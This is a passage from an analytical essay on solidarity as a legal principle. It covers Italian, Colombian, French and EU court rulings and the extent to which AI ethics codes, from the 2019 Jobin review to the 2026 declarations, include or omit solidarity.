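Iside Oprandi's son Davide received a polio vaccine under a 1966 Italian law that required parents to vaccinate children in their first year or face a fine. Oprandi looked after the boy, caught polio from him and suffered permanent spinal paralysis. She sued the Ministry of Health, complaining that nobody had warned her to be careful with his faeces and mucus. The court in Milan thought the ministry was not at fault, because the risk of infection was tiny. But it noted that Italian law compensated people when a lawful public measure damaged their property and had no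 such rule for damage to their health.

The Milan court referred the matter to Italy's Constitutional Court, whose *Sentenza 307/1990* (1990) shows how judges can reason with solidarity. The judges started from Article 32 of the constitution, which protects health both as a right of the individual and as an interest of the community. The state may compel a person to undergo treatment only if it protects other people too. Solidarity with others can justify exposing that person to a specific risk, but not sacrificing their health to protect everybody else's. The judges added that solidarity between the individual and the community is "obviously" reciprocal, so the community owes a fair indemnity to a person injured when the risk materialises. It also owes one to someone who caught the disease while caring for a vaccinated child, because the care was part of the treatment.

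The judges declared the statute unconstitutional insofar as it provided no indemnity. The indemnity could be less than full damages, which a victim could still claim by proving fault.

In this argument, solidarity requires parents to accept a small risk for the sake of other people's children, but limits that burden by requiring others to pay if the risk leads to an injury. Without this compensation, the law would have used Oprandi for the benefit of others. Solidarity differs from charity in the expectation that others would do the same, and here a court could enforce that expectation against the state.

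The judgment is weaker evidence that solidarity *clauses* matter. The judges relied on the idea of solidarity, but they decided the case under Article 32 and did not mention Article 2, which contains Italy's solidarity clause. One could also reach the same result by arguing that it is unfair for one woman to bear the burden of a benefit that everyone enjoys.

Parliament responded with Law 210 of 1992, which provides an indemnity for injuries from vaccines, blood transfusions and blood products. A judge who referred another case to the Corte costituzionale described the law's protection as based on solidarity. The amount of the indemnity remained controversial. One court that referred the question to the Corte costituzionale accepted that an indemnity can be lower than damages and that the state's finances matter, but found it strange that the law tied the amount to military pensions.

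In 2022 the Rome Court of Appeal asked the Corte costituzionale whether the state also owes anything to people harmed by a vaccine they took voluntarily. The case concerned the human papillomavirus vaccine, which public campaigns had recommended but no law required. The Court of Appeal argued that the community benefits from vaccination whether it is required or only recommended, and should therefore bear the loss. Nomos' *Sentenza n. 181 del 2023* (2023), a case note in an Italian law journal, reports that the challenge succeeded the following year. This time the grounds included Article 2, along with equality and health.

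### A kidnapped borrower

In Italy the state had to pay. Colombian judges have gone further and imposed duties of solidarity on private parties.

Jurgen Huelsz, a German immigrant, bought a cattle farm in Colombia with loans from two banks. By his account, he paid every instalment until November 1997, when FARC guerrillas kidnapped him on the farm. His relatives sold belongings and borrowed money to raise a ransom of 500 million pesos. When his wife's brother-in-law delivered it in June 1998, the guerrillas released Huelsz but kept the brother-in-law, and the family had to pay a second ransom for him. Huelsz's wife had meanwhile asked the banks for new terms, but they offered none. One bank sued while he was captive and the other four months after his release. Both demanded immediate repayment in full, under clauses that allowed this after a missed payment.

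Huelsz asked for a repayment plan he could meet, not for the debts to be cancelled. He brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. The Constitutional Court decided the case in *Sentencia T-520/03* (2003), with Rodrigo Escobar Gil as the reporting judge.

By then the court had a body of rulings on solidarity. Henríquez Viñas and Ragone report that in 1994 it described solidarity as a duty that falls on everyone "by the mere fact" of belonging to society. It also distinguished three uses of the principle: as a foundation of the state, as a guide to conduct, and as a criterion for judging whether private parties have violated fundamental rights. In later rulings, the court added that solidarity can limit a person's own rights.

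A duty this broad could require almost anything of almost anyone. *Sentencia T-520/03* narrowed it with two conditions. A judge may enforce the duty against a private party if failure to fulfil it affects someone's fundamental rights, and if that person is unprotected because the legislature has not regulated the matter. Huelsz's case met both conditions. Colombian law required employers to keep paying kidnapped employees' wages to their families, but it offered nothing to self-employed people or to hostages who fell behind on a loan.

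The court concluded that the banks could not demand the instalments that fell due during his captivity or in the year after his release. They could not charge default interest for that time or call in the whole loan. They kept their right to the principal and to ordinary interest, but had to renegotiate the interest on terms that allowed him to recover financially.

Ordinary contract law can justify part of this result. Huelsz could not pay while he was chained up in the jungle, and contract law has long excused debtors whom an overwhelming event prevents from paying. The judges accepted that his mental state and the ransom did not make payment impossible in the year after his release. They still did not let the banks demand the money that year, because doing so during his recovery would have endangered his return to a normal life. Solidarity therefore made the banks bear a cost that ordinary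 contract law would probably have left with him.

Critics of such rulings can fairly ask why these two banks should bear the cost. The banks were not responsible for the kidnapping, and a public fund for hostages would have spread the cost over all taxpayers. Banks also need to know in advance which misfortunes will suspend a loan. If kidnapping does, a flood or a serious illness might too. The two conditions reduce this problem but do not remove it, since lawmakers leave many gaps. The best defence of the ruling is probably that the legislature could have closed this gap at any time with a better scheme, and that until it did, someone had to bear the cost. A bank can wait a year for repayment more easily than a man just home from seven months of captivity can make payments.

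### Help for migrants

France has solidarity clauses, including a passage in the 1946 preamble on sharing the burdens of national calamities, but its most famous recent case depended on the principle of fraternity. Cédric Herrou, a farmer near the Italian border, helped migrants who had come over the mountains, and a court convicted him of assisting illegal entry, movement and residence. French law exempted people who gave certain kinds of humanitarian help, but only when they helped a foreigner to stay in the country, so driving the same person to the next town could still be a crime.

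On 6 July 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, held that fraternity is a principle of constitutional value. It based this on the national motto, "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity", in Article 2 of the constitution. From the principle it derived a freedom to help others for humanitarian purposes, whether or not the people helped are in the country legally. The legislature had to balance this freedom against public order, and had failed to do so because it did not exempt any help with movement inside France from punishment. Help with crossing the border remained punishable because it creates an unlawful situation.

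The ruling shows that a motto can acquire legal force after more than a century. It also shows why the survey's pairing of solidarity with fraternity is awkward. Herrou won the freedom to take on burdens for strangers, but the ruling obliged nobody to do so and gave the migrants no claim against anyone. An AI code that protected engineers who volunteer their time for a good cause would contain fraternity in this sense, but hardly the redistribution that Luengo-Oroz has in mind.

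### Gas, steel and refugees

The EU's treaties mention solidarity repeatedly, mostly about what member states owe one another in energy, asylum, financial emergencies and disasters. For a long time it was unclear whether these passages were justiciable, meaning that a court could apply them to decide a case. A court ruling in a dispute about a gas pipeline settled the question for energy.

The OPAL pipeline carried Russian gas through Germany. The European Commission allowed the Russian company Gazprom to use more of the pipeline's capacity. Poland objected that gas would now bypass the older routes across Polish territory, making Poland's supply less secure. Poland relied on Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which energy policy should pursue its aims "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States".

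Küçük's *Solidarity as a Fundamental Principle of EU Law* follows the case through two courts. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had considered the security of supply in the EU as a whole, but had not examined how diverting gas would affect Poland and weighed that against the benefits. Germany appealed, arguing among other things that the courts could not apply the principle of energy solidarity outside emergencies. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in 2021 in *Germany v Poland* (case C-848/19 P). It held that energy solidarity binds the EU's institutions and the member states at all times, and called solidarity a "fundamental principle of EU law".

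The duty that follows from this is more modest than it sounds. As Küçük points out, the General Court checked whether the Commission had taken Poland's interests into account, not whether it had struck the right balance. If the Commission had properly studied the effects on Poland and still favoured Gazprom, the court might have upheld its decision.

A duty of this kind still has some value, and it helps explain why Luengo-Oroz's definition of solidarity includes assessing long-term implications. Including this is puzzling if assessment is just prudence, but the pipeline case suggests how it can be more. The Commission had been prudent about the EU's total gas supply but had neglected to find out which member would lose, and how badly. Identifying the losers within a group is a plausible first step towards sharing their losses, although it is not yet sharing them.

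Küçük distinguishes three rationales for solidarity in EU law. Solidarity can be instrumental, with members making sacrifices to keep a common system working, or it can rest on values such as dignity and fairness, or on a common identity. The judges have mostly preferred the instrumental rationale. In a 1983 case about steel production quotas, the Court of Justice refused to exempt a company that argued that its survival was at stake, because one exemption would have led to others until the scheme collapsed. In the asylum cases, the judges also emphasised keeping the common system from breaking down.

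Instrumental solidarity is close to exchange. The steel companies accepted lower output because they all expected to gain from a stable market. The expected gain makes this kind of solidarity easier to justify to those who contribute, but it gives them no reason to help a member the system can do without. Küçük therefore argues that some measures make sense only on the basis of values. One is the EU's temporary "solidarity contribution" of 2022, a levy on the surplus profits of fossil fuel companies meant to protect vulnerable consumers from high energy prices. Companies challenged it as a violation of their property rights and their freedom to do business. Luengo-Oroz's proposals for AI follow the same principle as the levy, that those who profit exceptionally from a crisis should help those it hurts.

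Even when courts treat solidarity as a binding duty, states that do not accept it can refuse to comply for years. In 2015 the EU adopted a scheme to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, with quotas based partly on population and economic strength. Slovakia and Hungary challenged the scheme in court and lost. The judges also rejected an argument about cultural and linguistic composition, reasoning that letting states choose people by ethnicity would defeat solidarity altogether. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still refused to take part, and in 2020 the Court of Justice found that they had broken EU law.

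The Charter and the treaties both refer to solidarity, but for different relationships. Luengo-Oroz cites the Charter, whose Title IV is about workers, patients and people in need. The case law that has made solidarity a fundamental principle is mainly about states. Küçük thinks this new status allows people to invoke solidarity in fields where the treaties do not mention it, such as data governance. That would bring the principle closer to AI, but Küçük's claim is a forecast about future cases.

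### Decoration and vagueness

Even given these rulings, most solidarity clauses may be merely symbolic. The four main cases are well known because solidarity made a difference in them, so they cannot show how often it does. The passage on solidarity in Peru's article on education, for example, is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

The Latin American evidence is uneven in the same way. Henríquez Viñas and Ragone conclude that solidarity has "effective normative value" in the constitutions of Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, meaning that it directs public authorities, guides the interpretation of rights and can be enforced in court. For Colombia they cite a long series of judgments, and for Venezuela they report how its highest court has interpreted the principle. For Ecuador and Bolivia they mainly cite the constitutions themselves, which cannot show whether anyone obeys them. The charge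 that solidarity is merely decorative is false for Colombia but remains open for the other three countries, especially Bolivia, whose constitution lists many values.

Another objection is that solidarity is too vague for law, even if a clause invoking it has real effects. If judges can read anything into "solidarity", they end up making decisions about money that belong to parliaments, and citizens cannot foresee what they owe. Küçük concedes that the principle is "naturally rather vague" but denies that it needs a clear definition to operate. The case law gives some support to this view. Many legal terms, such as "good faith" and "reasonable care", were no clearer at first, and judges made them usable one case at a time.

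The courts gave solidarity legal effect by tying it to a more definite right, rule or duty. In Italy this was the right to health, in Colombia a fundamental right that no statute protected, in France an existing exemption in criminal law, and in the EU the Commission's duty to examine the relevant facts. Solidarity alone did not decide any of the four cases. The remedies were also limited, since Oprandi was entitled to an indemnity but not full damages, and Huelsz still had to repay the banks.

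Solidarity can be precise enough for law, but this depends on people with the authority to define it and a surrounding body of rules for them to work with. AI ethics codes usually have neither. If a company's code contained the sentence "we act in solidarity with those affected by our products", no court would spend thirty years working out what it meant. The drafters would have to define it themselves, with wording closer to the German formula than to the Romanian clause on national unity.

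Finally, the sceptic argues that a country can practise solidarity without naming it in its constitution. Denmark has one of the most generous welfare states in the world, and its constitution mentions neither solidarity nor fraternity. Britain created the National Health Service without a written constitution. Venezuela's constitution refers to solidarity in twelve provisions, one of which promises a free public health system, yet in the 2010s its hospitals ran out of basic medicines. Three countries can't establish the average effect of a solidarity clause, but they show that such a clause is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to share one another's costs.

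Often the commitment to solidarity is in a statute rather than the constitution. The German constitution does not base health insurance on solidarity, but the statute that governs it describes the insured as a "community of solidarity" and sets contributions by income. Searching only the constitution would miss the most important solidarity scheme in the country. Searching AI ethics codes for the word "solidarity" could likewise miss commitments made elsewhere. A constitutional solidarity clause mainly helps people whom ordinary laws have overlooked, such as a kidnapped self-employed mechanic whose situation legislators had not considered.

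## What AI ethics codes say about solidarity

Luengo-Oroz took his figure of 6 codes in 84 from Jobin and colleagues, who labelled the ideas in each document and then sorted the labels into groups. Containing the word "solidarity" was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a document to count towards the solidarity group.

### The count of 2019

No complete register of AI ethics codes existed, so the reviewers assembled their own collection. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed such codes, 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and 17 by following the references in documents they had already found. They found another 12 before the search closed on 23 April 2019. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

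One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the 84 texts, and 1,180 of these labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped them into eleven categories. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, followed by privacy (47), beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14) and dignity (13). Solidarity came last, with 6. A single sentence could be enough for a document to be counted, so the ranking doesn't measure how seriously issuers took a theme.

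The review's short passage on solidarity cites six documents, four of them mainly on work and welfare. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, and the South Korean government both call for a strong social safety net. A report from Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment proposes redistributing the benefits of AI so that social cohesion does not suffer. The review cites Women Leading in AI, a campaigning network, on the effects of AI on the labour market. The other two documents come from groups that advise the European Commission. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, calls for respect for potentially vulnerable people. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies warns that collecting data about individuals may undermine solidarity and encourage "radical individualism".

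These demands are directed at different parties. Only a state can provide a national safety net, so a software company could endorse the Korean demand without changing anything it does. A company can respect vulnerable users by making its product accessible, without anyone taking on a burden for anyone else. The warning about individualism concerns whether people will keep sharing risks once they know a lot about each other's risks.

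The count probably misses at least two documents. One is the Montreal Declaration, which has a principle called solidarity. Jobin and colleagues included the declaration in their sample, but they cite the preliminary 2017 text. According to the news agency Pressenza, that version had seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The final version added solidarity. The university unveiled it on 4 December 2018, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), more than four months before the search closed. Luengo-Oroz cites the declaration straight after his figure, so he is probably citing a seventh document.

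The other is the report by Floridi and colleagues, which was also in the sample. It appeals to solidarity between generations, but outside its list of principles, which may be why it was not counted. With both added, the figure would be 8 in 84, just under 10%, and solidarity would still be last.

Many codes call for AI's benefits to be shared, which is a more serious problem for the claim that they omit solidarity. Jobin and colleagues classified such passages under beneficence, where they cite 19 documents that call for AI to be shared, or to benefit everyone, humanity, society or as many people as possible. OpenAI, Sony, Telefónica and DeepMind are among the issuers. Only three of the 19 are among the six documents counted under solidarity.

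Solidarity, as defined here, requires someone to give something up, so most of this does not qualify. The Finnish report meets the definition when it refers to redistribution. A general statement that AI should benefit everyone does not, because a product can benefit its buyers and its maker at the same time. A company can sincerely hope that its products benefit humanity while keeping every cent they earn. Still, the 19 documents show that concern about who gains from AI was much more common in 2019 than "6 in 84" suggests.

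The reviewers thought solidarity and sustainability might be "flying under the radar" of AI ethics, and recommended paying more attention to both. They also regretted that the codes contained little about using AI expertise to address humanitarian problems.

### Two hundred documents

Corrêa and colleagues should have been able to show whether the gap persisted, since their review is more than twice as large and their initial list of principles included solidarity. But solidarity is missing from their final 17 categories, and they do not explain why.

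The reviewers read the documents in batches and recorded which principles each contained and in what words. One person then went over everything and merged similar principles. A principle kept its own category only if it appeared more than ten times and could not fit into another category unless that category was redefined. Solidarity must have failed at least one of these tests. If it had been as common as in the earlier review, it would have appeared in about 14 of the 200 documents and passed the first. So either it was rarer in the larger sample, or the reviewers decided that it fitted into another category.

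Solidarity could have been merged into several of the final categories. One is labour rights. Another covers cooperation, fair competition and open source, and includes joint action towards common goals. Sustainability, which the reviewers describe as a form of "intergenerational justice", could absorb solidarity between generations. If this happened, readers who want more solidarity in the codes will regret the merger, while sceptics can cite it as support for the view that other principles already cover solidarity.

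The larger sample is also less informative about recent codes than its 2023 date implies, because 129 of the 200 documents appeared between 2017 and 2019, the period that the first review covers. Corrêa and colleagues have published their data, including the wording each document uses to support its principles, so anyone could search it for references to solidarity.

### The Montreal Declaration

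The Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has the most developed treatment of solidarity of any AI code. It contains ten unranked principles and about sixty sub-principles. It came out of a long consultation with citizens, experts, officials and companies, and is addressed to politicians and anyone who takes part in developing AI. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the solidarity principle "is not found in other documents", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This is nearly right, but nine months before the final declaration, the European Group on Ethics had named solidarity alongside two other values in a single principle.

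The principle requires the development of AI to be "compatible with maintaining the bonds of solidarity among people and generations". This requirement forbids AI from damaging existing bonds but doesn't oblige anyone to create new ones. The declaration's equity principle is more demanding, since under it AI "must contribute" to a just and equitable society.

Six sub-principles spell out what solidarity involves:

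1. AI must not threaten fulfilling human relationships, and should aim to foster them and to reduce isolation.
2. Developers must design AI to collaborate with people on complex tasks, and it should encourage people to work together.
3. AI should not replace people in duties that depend on good human relationships.
4. Health care systems that use AI must consider how much a patient's relationships with family and staff matter.
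5. AI development should not encourage cruelty towards robots that look or behave like people or animals.
6. AI should improve risk management and foster "a more equitable and mutual distribution of individual and collective risks".

The first four are about human contact. They would give a hospital a reason not to replace its night nurses with a chatbot, even if the chatbot answered faster and the patients had agreed to it. This is a real requirement that someone could breach, but the four seem to require no one to take on a burden for someone else, except perhaps the hospital that keeps paying the nurses. They protect the bond that solidarity needs and that Luengo-Oroz's definition neglects. The fifth is harder to connect with solidarity. Its drafters may have thought that being cruel to lifelike robots makes people crueller to each other.

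The sixth sub-principle calls for a mutual distribution of risks, which the warehouse worker's health fund provides when healthy members pay for sick ones. If an insurer uses an accurate prediction of cancer to turn a woman away, it makes the distribution less mutual, and the sub-principle is a ground for objecting. However, the same sentence also calls for AI to improve risk management, and an insurer could say that it does this by identifying bad risks and declining them. Both aims were probably meant to apply together, but the declaration does not say which should give way when they conflict. The wording "should help" is also weaker than the "must" in some of the other sub-principles.

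Most of what Luengo-Oroz calls solidarity appears in the Montréal Declaration's equity principle. Under that principle, AI development must produce social and economic benefits for all by reducing inequalities. The principle also supports sharing algorithms and data openly, and having society recognise users' digital activity as labour that "creates value". That recognition is close to his proposal of royalties for people whose data trained a model. Without its solidarity principle, the declaration would still address almost all of his concern with who gets the money, but it would no longer protect the nurses.

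### Solidarity inside justice

Other public bodies have named solidarity without giving it a principle of its own. The European Group on Ethics' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) derives nine principles from the values in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. One is headed "Justice, equity, and solidarity". It calls for fair access to AI and new ways of distributing the benefits of automation. It also warns that detailed information about individuals will put pressure on systems of mutual assistance such as social insurance and health care.

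This worry is more specific than anything in the Montreal Declaration. A fund's members share costs partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If data and prediction remove much of that uncertainty, members with good prospects have less reason to stay. Barbara Prainsack, whose definition of solidarity depends on people recognising a similarity with others, was a member of the group. Elsewhere in the statement, the group criticises governments that score their citizens, objecting that such systems create "different kinds of people" where there are only different properties of people. This objection fits Prainsack's definition, because a member with a high risk score may begin to look like another kind of person to the rest of the fund, although all of them can still fall ill.

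Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, published its opinion in October 2019, the same month as Luengo-Oroz's letter and too late to be included in the 2019 review. "Justice and solidarity" is one of the opinion's seven general principles. Its brief explanation covers fair access, distributive justice, participation in society and social cohesion, and would read much the same if the heading were only "justice".

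UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, brought the word "solidarity" to a wider audience with its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The recommendation sets out four values and ten principles. One of the values is living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, which the recommendation says requires an organic and "uncalculated" bond of solidarity between people. None of the principles is called solidarity, but the principle of fairness gives the most technologically advanced countries a responsibility of solidarity to make sure that the least advanced share in the benefits of AI.

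The two passages use the word differently. An uncalculated bond sounds more like the Good Samaritan than like a fund whose members expect the same of each other. The responsibility of advanced countries, which is part of fairness, is at least a duty that requires something specific of particular countries. A country that kept all its best AI systems to itself would fail in it. The duty runs in only one direction, since nothing suggests what poorer countries might do for richer ones. Luengo-Oroz could still point to it as the closest thing to his own idea in an international AI text.

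### How the EU's expert group lost the word

In its guidelines, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence started from solidarity but ended without it. The group opened its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) to consultation on 18 December 2018, two weeks after the Montreal launch, and published the final text the following April.

The final guidelines begin with fundamental rights from the EU treaties and the Charter, and sort those most relevant to AI into five families: human dignity; the freedom of the individual; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. The paragraph on the fourth family mostly explains equality. For AI, the group writes, equality means that a system must not produce unfairly biased results. It also means adequate respect for people at risk of exclusion, including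 workers, women, people with disabilities, ethnic minorities and children. The paragraph does not explain what solidarity adds, but it is the reason the guidelines are among the six documents in the 2019 count.

The group derived four ethical principles from the rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Solidarity no longer appears in the headings, but a footnote links fairness to the Charter's rights on non-discrimination, solidarity and justice. The text on fairness also includes a commitment to a just distribution of both benefits and costs, which at this stage could still cover the warehouse worker's fund.

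The group then turns the principles into seven requirements that developers are supposed to work with. The requirement based on fairness covers unfair bias, accessibility and the participation of people whom a system affects. The distribution of costs has no heading. The group keeps one part of the Charter's "Solidarity" title, the opening right of workers to information and consultation, by recommending that organisations inform and consult workers when they introduce AI. The 2020 checklist also includes questions about whether a system could de-skill the workforce and what the developer has done about it. It is better to consult a translator before replacing her, but consultation does not provide her with an income.

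The group lost solidarity more through repeated rewording than by rejecting it. Each rewording was fairly reasonable but said less about sharing burdens. Later documents repeated the shortened version. *Towards a responsible innovation*, a report on AI in policing by Interpol and the UN's crime research institute, lists the values behind the group's guidelines. It includes equality and non-discrimination but omits solidarity, the third item in the group's own heading. The AI Act's Recital 27 repeats only the guidelines' seven requirements.

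### Newer texts

Most of the prominent texts since then also include some of the substance of solidarity without using the word. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its AI principles in 2024. The values it lists include fairness, social justice and labour rights, but not solidarity. Under the principles, adhering governments should ensure a fair transition for workers and support those whom AI displaces. A passage on social protection might well count as solidarity under the 2019 review's rules.

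The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Its article on equality goes beyond a ban on discrimination by also committing states to adopt measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. The EU's AI Act applies more directly to insurers. It classes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, so the developer has to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act does not stop an insurer whose system meets these requirements from charging sick people more.

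The Vatican often uses the word "solidarity". *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments published in January 2025, warns that using machines to replace the relationship between patients and carers could worsen the loneliness of illness instead of encouraging solidarity with the sick. The Montreal Declaration's recommendation for health care systems is very similar, although the two documents come from different traditions.

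In 2026 the international texts have focused more on access and safety. On 6 October the UN's Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights, without a vote. The legal scholar Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The preamble mentions digital divides within and between countries, and decent labour standards. It also calls for technology transfer, knowledge sharing and access to open models, so that developing countries can participate fully in discussions and processes on AI. These measures overlap with what UNESCO calls a responsibility of solidarity, but their stated aim is participation, and a country can participate fully and still lose jobs to AI.

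The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, opens with a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all". Wide availability again costs the seller nothing if the customers pay, so it does not require solidarity, although the phrase "common responsibility" suggests it.

A week later the European Group on Ethics issued a joint statement with the Commission's chief scientific advisors, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The abstract recommends stronger testing for risky systems, enforcement of existing law and less dependence on foreign developers. Its final recommendation is that Europe safeguard security, fundamental rights, democratic accountability and human agency. Solidarity is not on this list, although the Group had put it in the heading of a principle in 2018.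 The change of emphasis is understandable given how much more capable AI systems have become. Fundamental rights in the EU also include those in the Charter's "Solidarity" title, though the abstract doesn't mention this.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) does not use the word "solidarity", although trade unions are among the declaration's supporters. A coalition finalised its 33 principles in New Orleans in January. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as supporters, alongside evangelical leaders and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The declaration still contains much of the substance of solidarity, as a comparison with the Montreal text shows.

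| | Université de Montréal, 2018 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "solidarity" | Heading of one of ten principles | Absent |
| Human relationships | AI must not threaten them and should foster them | AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities and local connections |
| Work | AI should not replace people where relationships matter | Changes to work need democratic support |
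| Gains from AI | Benefits for all through less inequality | Prosperity "should be shared broadly" |
| Future people | Bonds between generations | No severe limits on humanity's future options |
| Risks and losses | More equitable and mutual distribution | Legal liability for developers and deployers |

The two declarations agree most closely about relationships, which the newer one protects under "Defense of Family and Community Bonds". Both also hold that many people should gain from AI, but neither explains who should pay for that or how much. They differ on losses. The newer declaration holds companies responsible for defects, false descriptions of what their systems can do and inadequate safety controls, which will help people injured by badly made systems.

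The right to sue over a defect will not help a person in the position of Iside Oprandi, who caught polio although the ministry had apparently done nothing wrong. If a sound medical system, used as intended, misses one tumour in ten thousand, there may be no defect for the patient to sue over. The Université de Montréal declaration discusses this sort of case under responsibility and concludes that it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used the system. It does not address who should look after the patient. In Oprandi's case, the Italian judges made the community pay. The declaration's sentence about a mutual distribution of risks could support the same answer, but the declaration does not connect it to the passage on blame.

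## Why most codes leave solidarity out

The omission of solidarity from AI codes would count against Luengo-Oroz's proposal if the drafters had considered it and decided it didn't belong. It is hardly an argument against including solidarity if they started from a list that happened not to contain it, or wrote "fair distribution" and thought that was enough.

At least six explanations are plausible. Drafters may have inherited their list of principles from medicine, come from too few countries, or worked for companies that did not want to pay. They may also have been writing for engineers, put solidarity under other headings, or noticed that the public was not asking for it. These explanations differ on which codes would be likely to mention solidarity. The evidence is thin in places because the 2019 review counted only six documents under solidarity, so adding or removing one can change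 a comparison considerably.

### A list borrowed from medicine

Principlism became famous through a 1979 textbook by two Americans, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Its four principles suit the decisions a doctor makes with a patient: whether the patient has agreed to the treatment, whether it will help, whether it could do harm, and whether it is fair to give it to this patient while others are waiting. These decisions don't require asking who pays into the health fund, or why. If writers of AI codes adopted this list, they started from one that omits solidarity, and codes with a different starting point would be expected to mention it more often.

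The best-known example of the borrowing is AI4People, in which Floridi and colleagues added explicability to the four medical principles. They justify the addition because a small fraction of humanity designs AI while nearly everyone else lives with the results. They conclude that people must be able to understand AI systems and hold someone accountable for them. The same inequality could have led them to a principle about sharing the gains, but they already covered that under justice, in a section called "Promoting Prosperity and Preserving Solidarity".

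The AI4People framework includes solidarity as half of another principle's subtitle. One of its 20 recommendations is also to develop, perhaps with insurers, a "solidarity mechanism" for severe risks in industries that rely heavily on AI. The recommendation does not explain how the mechanism would work, but a fund of this kind could compensate a patient whose tumour was missed by a sound medical AI system, which is more than most codes offer.

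AI4People cannot have caused most of the gap, because it appeared in November 2018, after many of the 84 documents. Its committee found that existing principles fitted the headings of medical ethics, but did not derive a code from them. The fit could reflect a common origin or just how broad the headings are. The influence of medical ethics is easier to see in the European Commission's expert group, where solidarity disappeared from the headings when the group moved from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to four principles that closely resemble the medical ones. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* also starts from the Charter, but it stays with that list and keeps solidarity as one of its design values.

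Inheritance from medical ethics can explain why solidarity was missing from AI codes at the start, but not why so few drafters added it. Medical ethics has other lists besides the four principles, and one of them includes solidarity. Article 13 of UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005) encourages solidarity among human beings and international cooperation towards that end. This is not a strong commitment, but a drafter who wanted a medical precedent could have used it. Drafters were also willing to add principles that didn't come from medicine, since transparency is the most common principle in AI codes and is not one of the four.

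### Countries and languages

If codes omit solidarity because of who wrote them, the omission should be less common where solidarity is a familiar political word. At least in constitutional texts, it is not a familiar word in the United States or the United Kingdom, which issued 34 of the 84 documents. The American constitution mentions neither solidarity nor fraternity, and the UK has no single written constitution.

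Jobin and colleagues' list of documents allows a rough test. They counted six documents under solidarity, including three of the 19 from the European Union and none of the 20 from the United States. This fits the prediction, but if origin made no difference, all three would still fall on the European side by chance about one time in nine. Companies also wrote nine of the American documents and only five of the European ones, so the difference could be between company documents and the rest. None of the three French documents or the one Italian document is among the six, although both countries have solidarity clauses and courts that have used solidarity or fraternity to decide cases.

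Floridi and colleagues compared six documents and found that only the statement by the European Group on Ethics defended systems of mutual assistance such as social insurance. They suggested that this might be because the group is European.

A more serious limitation is that the review excluded texts in Spanish and Portuguese. Jobin and colleagues concede that their sample may lean towards English. Telefónica and the South Korean government were included because they published in English, but a Colombian or Brazilian ministry that wrote only for its own citizens would have been left out. Many Latin American constitutions mention solidarity, so the review excluded documents in which one would most expect to find the word.

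In *Towards a more comprehensive AI ethics*, a policy brief from an African research institute, Timcke and Schültken call the discussion of AI ethics one-sided and say that the concerns of the Global North drive it, above all privacy, biased data and the opacity of AI systems. This plausibly describes the usual list of principles, but it doesn't show that drafters elsewhere would have chosen solidarity. They might equally have added development, sovereignty or access to computing power.

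The larger review by Corrêa and colleagues gave solidarity no category of its own. According to The Week's *Challenges in implementing 'normative' AI guidelines, say researchers* (2023), Corrêa said the team had actively looked for documents from Asia, Latin America and Africa because earlier work had concentrated on North America and Europe. Because the sample included more countries, the missing category is evidence against the idea that a narrow sample produced the gap. It isn't decisive, since the reviewers may have merged solidarity into another category. Labour rights, a theme close to solidarity, did get a category and appeared in 19.5% of the documents, which made it almost three times as common as solidarity had been in 2019. However, the term "labour rights" doesn't express the idea of a bond or of bearing burdens.

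### The cost to companies

Critics often argue that AI ethics codes serve the people who write them. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compares 22 major guidelines and shares Mittelstadt's suspicion that self-regulation helps industry fend off binding laws. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook. A company can cite its membership whenever somebody questions how seriously it takes its responsibilities.

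If Hagendorff is right, we should expect companies to prefer principles they can satisfy by themselves. They can make a system more private or more transparent without a new law. Solidarity, as Luengo-Oroz understands it, involves royalties and taxes on automation. A company that endorsed it would invite the kind of legislation its code was supposed to make unnecessary.

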